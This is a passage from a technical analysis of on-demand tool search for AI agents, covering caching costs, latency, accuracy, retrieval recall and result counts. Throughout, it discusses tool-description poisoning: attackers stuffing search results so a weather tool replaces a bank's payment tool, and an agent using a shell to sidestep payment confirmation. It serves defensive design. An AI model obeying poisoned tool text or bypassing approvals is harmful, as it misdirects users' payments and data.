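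In *Tool Attention Is All You Need*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) report a 95% reduction, from 47,300 to 2,400 tokens per turn, in a simulation with 120 tools. They keep a short summary of every tool in context and estimate that the summaries take about 4,800 tokens in total. The 2,400 figure therefore seems to exclude the summaries, and including them would lower the saving to about 85%. The summaries also weaken the paper's claim that a poisoned description unrelated to the request never reaches the model. Each summary contains a shortened description, and a short malicious rule could survive the shortening.

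### Money

When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, prompt caching lets the provider reuse its stored computation for that text and charge much less for it. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, a twentieth of the ordinary input price, which implies an ordinary price of $4. Storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary price, or $5 per million tokens.

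Suppose a catalog has 80 tools with definitions of 700 tokens each, the size that *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu et al., 2026) gives for a typical server such as GitHub's. Up-front loading puts 56,000 tokens of definitions into every request. With on-demand loading, the model starts with a 500-token search tool, and one search adds five definitions, or 3,500 tokens.

Now take a task that needs ten model turns with up-front loading, and eleven with tool search because of the search. The table counts only the definitions and the search tool, at Opus 5.5 prices:

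| | Up-front loading | On-demand loading | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 560,000 | 40,500 | 519,500 (93%) |
| Cost without caching | $2.240 | $0.162 | $2.078 (93%) |
| Cost if this task fills the cache | $0.381 | $0.027 | $0.354 (93%) |
| Cost if the cache is already full | $0.112 | $0.025 | $0.087 (78%) |

The last row applies when other sessions of the same application have recently cached the same opening text. The model processes about 520,000 fewer tokens in every case, but this saves two dollars without caching and nine cents with a full cache.

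Tool search may save no money on a single tool call. With up-front loading and a full cache, the model reads the 56,000 tokens twice, once to make the call and once to answer, which costs 2.24 cents. Tool search takes three turns and costs 1.85 cents, nearly all of it for storing the five new definitions. But the model also rereads the conversation in the extra turn. If the conversation contains 20,000 cached tokens, rereading it costs 0.4 cents, which cancels the saving even though the model has processed 92% fewer tokens of tool definitions.

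Cheaper caching further weakens the financial case for loading tool definitions on demand. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones, a tenth of the ordinary price, compared with a twentieth for Opus 5.5. With a full cache, on-demand loading would save 24 cents on the ten-turn task with Opus 5 and nine cents with Opus 5.5.

Caching makes tool definitions cheap but leaves them in context. As Microsoft points out, cached tokens still compete for the model's attention, and a poisoned rule can steer the model just as well when it is cached. A developer who looks only at the bill could reasonably load 80 cached definitions up front, which would expose the model to all of them.

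### Why new definitions go at the end

Anthropic and OpenAI add newly discovered tool definitions at the end of the context so that the cache for everything before them stays valid. If the new definitions went near the start with the others, the provider would have to cache the whole conversation again. For a 50,000-token conversation on Opus 5.5, that costs 25 cents, while reading it from the cache costs one cent.

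Sadani and Kumar's outline of their system lists the selected definitions before the conversation history. If the prompt follows that order, every change in the selection discards the cached history, and reprocessing it could easily take more computation than the shorter list of tools saves.

### Delay

The search itself is fast. MCPProxy's *Pure BM25 Hits 14% Accuracy at Scale* (2026) reports a benchmark by StackOne, another tool vendor, in which BM25 took less than a millisecond, embedding search 50 to 200 milliseconds and a reranker 200 to 500. Most of the delay comes from the extra model turn, which Anthropic says takes hundreds of milliseconds to seconds.

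The extra turn for a search matters more in short tasks. It adds 10% to the number of turns in a ten-turn task, but 50% to a task with a single tool call. Schlapbach says that designs that show summaries first and details later need two to three times as many tool calls. With Hermes's three bridge tools, one action can take three calls. OpenAI's model can open several namespaces in one search call, which saves turns when a task needs tools from different groups. One extra turn is still a small delay compared with Tool-Guard, which made tasks take 3.7 times as long.

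In December 2025, Stacklok timed complete requests using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2,792 tools. They took an average of 12.05 seconds with Anthropic's BM25 search, 13.55 with its regex search and 5.75 with Stacklok's own search tool. Stacklok ran its own tool locally and doesn't know how much time Anthropic's servers or the network added. It also had no baseline without search, because the 2,792 definitions came to 206,073 tokens, too many for the context window. The figures therefore don't show how much delay tool search adds. Tool search also shortens the context, which then takes less time to process. OpenAI says tool search makes requests faster, but its announcement gives no timings.

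### When vendors advise against it

Anthropic recommends ordinary tool calling when there are fewer than ten tools, when every request uses every tool, or when all the definitions together take less than 100 tokens. It recommends tool search when the definitions take more than 10,000 tokens. OpenAI advises loading functions up front if there are only a few or if most tasks need them, and comparing task completion, token use and delay on typical requests before choosing. Microsoft considers tool search worth testing for agents with more than 10 to 15 tools, but less useful if the agent nearly always uses the same few or if the descriptions are vague and can't be improved.

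According to Barbaste and colleagues, Hermes replaces the definitions from MCP servers and plugins with its three bridge tools when those definitions would exceed 10% of the context window. In a million-token window, it would reach that threshold at about 140 tools of 700 tokens each.

### Does the agent choose better?

A short list of tools can help the model pick the right one. Anthropic says that accuracy declines beyond 30 to 50 available tools, and in its internal tests tool search improved results on MCP tasks considerably. Anthropic has not published the tasks, so nobody else can check these gains. Stacklok ran similar tests with its own search tool:

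| Model | Tested by | All tools loaded | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 49% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Stacklok | 94.6% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stacklok | 83.2% | 92.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Stacklok | 38% | 69.4% |

Models that did badly with a long tool list gained the most accuracy from a shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4, which did well with the long list, lost a little. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.4, the newest model with a published comparison, found the same accuracy with both. The models of late 2026 may therefore gain little from a shorter list, at least while the full catalog fits in the context.

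Microsoft's results were worse. After Microsoft improved the text its search uses to find tools, accuracy rose by about 55% but was still about 4% below that of a model with the full catalog. If both percentages are relative, accuracy before the improvement was only about 62% of the full-catalog figure. Accuracy was probably lower with search because a model can't choose a tool the search has missed.

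### How often the search misses

Researchers measure this with recall at $k$, the share of the needed tools that appear among the first $k$ results. If $R_q$ is the set of tools that query $q$ needs, and $Q$ is the set of test queries, then

$$\text{Recall@}k=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{|R_q\cap \text{Top-}k(q)|}{|R_q|}$$

When each query needs exactly one tool, this is simply the share of queries for which the search finds it. Microsoft measured recall at 10 on the three parts of ToolRet:

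| Search method | Web | Code | Customized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool search | 46.0% | 39.6% | 41.4% |
| BM25 | 24.6% | 28.2% | 32.4% |
| Reranker (BGE-reranker-v2-gemma) | 45.9% | 38.2% | 49.4% |

Microsoft calls this strong retrieval quality, which is fair compared with BM25, but in all three parts of ToolRet its ten results contained fewer than half of the tools the queries needed. ToolRet is a hard test because its catalog is so large. Microsoft also left out the instruction that the benchmark supplies with each query, since producing one in a real product would require another model call.

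Companies that offer tools for agents have tested smaller catalogs:

| Test | Tools | Search method | Right tool among the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacklok | 2,792 | Anthropic's tool search | 48% |
| Stacklok | 2,792 | Stacklok's mix of BM25 and embeddings | 98% |
| Arcade | 4,027 | Anthropic's regular expressions | 56% |
| Arcade | 4,027 | Anthropic's BM25 | 64% |
| StackOne, reported by MCPProxy | up to 916 | BM25 | 87% |

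The companies have an interest in these results. Arcade's test used only 25 requests, and its two figures differ by two of them. Stacklok had a model write each query from a particular tool and counted a search as successful only if it returned that tool. This rule may be too strict, since a catalog collected from many servers probably contains several tools that do the same thing, but it can't explain most of the difference, because Stacklok's own search reached 98% under it. Both tests of Anthropic's search date from 2025, and a current model might write better queries.

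Recall also falls as the catalog grows, as it did in Rai's gateway tests.

Many misses come from poor descriptions. Pan, Chard and colleagues (2025), in *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing*, tested this on Rhea, a server that searches thousands of bioinformatics tools. They had a model write 380 queries from training tutorials, each with one correct tool. For example, a request for a tool to evaluate "RNA-Seq transcript assemblers" should find `gffcompare`, whose name gives little hint of its purpose. Recall was lowest when the index held only tool names, and it improved as they added descriptions, longer documentation and finally the project's README file.

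A README gives both honest and hostile providers more chances to match a query. Rhea therefore shows how improving recall can mean putting more third-party text in the index, even if the model never reads most of it.

Tool descriptions in public MCP servers are often bad. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 servers and found repeated tool names in 73% of them. In 3,449 servers, the descriptions gave wrong meanings for parameters, and in 3,093 they didn't explain what the tool returns. In a choice among five equivalent servers, the one with a good description was selected 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

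Microsoft found the same problem in its search, which failed when descriptions used generic words such as "get", "manage" or "REST API". Its solution is a field where the developer adds search terms that only the search engine uses. For example, a tool called `execute_query` could have the terms "analytics", "dashboard" and "sales report". For a developer worried about poisoning, this is a better way to raise recall than longer descriptions, because the developer writes the added words and they don't enter the model's context.

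The more tools a task needs, the more likely the agent is to miss one. If each search finds its tool 87% of the time, independently of the others, three searches all succeed in $0.87^3$, or 66%, of tasks. With a 64% success rate per search, that falls to 26%. The agent can search again, so actual success rates should be higher.

### What the agent does after a miss

The agent can search again with other words, but this takes another turn and gives a poisoned tool another chance to appear. If the search returns five definitions of 700 tokens each, it also uses another 3,500 tokens.

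The agent may also give up and tell the user that it can't do the task. This is inconvenient but usually safe, though it can happen too early, and Microsoft advises developers to tell the agent to search before it concludes that a capability is missing. In Sadani and Kumar's design, the application rejects any call to a tool that the selection step left out and tells the model to ask a question or use what it has. This blocks calls made with guessed parameters, but the model still lacks the missing tool.

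Choosing a worse tool from the results is riskier. If the search misses `make_payment` but returns a payment tool from the weather service, the model may well use the weather service's tool because nothing else seems to fit. An attacker can cause this by filling the results with their own tools, but it could also happen without an attack if the bank's tool has a vague description.

An agent that doesn't find the tool it needs can use a shell instead, if it has one. A shell is a general tool for running commands on the computer. Malik and colleagues compare the two methods for a database query. An MCP tool can limit the agent to reading, keep the password on the server and log each request. Through the shell, the agent logs in with an administrator's password and could delete the data. A harmful instruction from a web page could also do more damage if the agent is running commands, since the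 agent could read private files or send them elsewhere.

These are Malik and colleagues' judgements, not measured attack rates, and a well-configured sandbox would remove part of the risk. The shell adds risk mainly when it has wider rights than the tool the search missed, or when using it skips a confirmation step. For example, requiring approval for every call to `make_payment` doesn't protect a user if the agent pays through a command-line program instead.

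None of the retrieval tests measured how often agents react in each of these ways. The danger is probably greatest for tools that people rarely use. Microsoft's examples include replacing a leaked password, recovering a failed deployment and inspecting an audit log. These are sensitive jobs, and a poor substitute could do serious damage.

Keeping such tools loaded removes the risk of missing them. Microsoft's platform lets developers pin tools and automatically pins each user's most used tools, which can keep a third party's text in context during unrelated tasks.

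### How many results to return

Returning more results makes it less likely that the agent misses a tool, but puts more third-party text into the context. Take the earlier catalog of 200 tools, with results chosen at random and definitions of 700 tokens:

| Results per search ($k$) | Tokens loaded | Exposure, 1 poisoned tool | Exposure, 30 poisoned tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 0.5% | 15% |
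| 5 | 3,500 | 2.5% | 56% |
| 10 | 7,000 | 5% | 81% |
| 20 | 14,000 | 10% | 97% |

The first few extra search results improve recall the most. In StackOne's benchmark, BM25 ranked the right tool first for only 14% of queries but placed it in the top five for 87%, so returning more than five results could add at most 13 points. There would be more to gain on ToolRet, where ten results still missed more than half of the tools.

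A very small $k$ can even increase exposure, because the agent has to search more often. If each new search has the same chance of finding the right tool, the agent needs on average $1/\text{Recall@}k$ searches and loads $k/\text{Recall@}k$ definitions. With StackOne's figures for BM25 and for embedding search, which ranked the right tool first for 38% of queries and in the top five for 85%, this gives:

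| Search method | $k$ | Average searches | Definitions loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| BM25 | 5 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Embeddings | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Embeddings | 5 | 1.2 | 5.9 |

With BM25, returning one result at a time would load more definitions than returning five and take six more turns. With embeddings, it would load fewer than half as many but take one or two extra turns. These averages are rough, since repeated searches will tend to keep missing a badly described tool and may return some of the same definitions. But they suggest that a developer should improve the ranking before lowering $k$.

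A poisoned description written to match the task doesn't appear in search results at random, so the effect of $k$ depends on its rank. In the earlier BM25 example, the bank's `make_payment` initially ranked above the poisoned weather tool, so a search that returned only the best match would have excluded the weather tool. After the attacker repeated "payment" often enough to reverse the order, the same search would have returned only the weather tool, and the agent would have had to search again to find `make_payment`.
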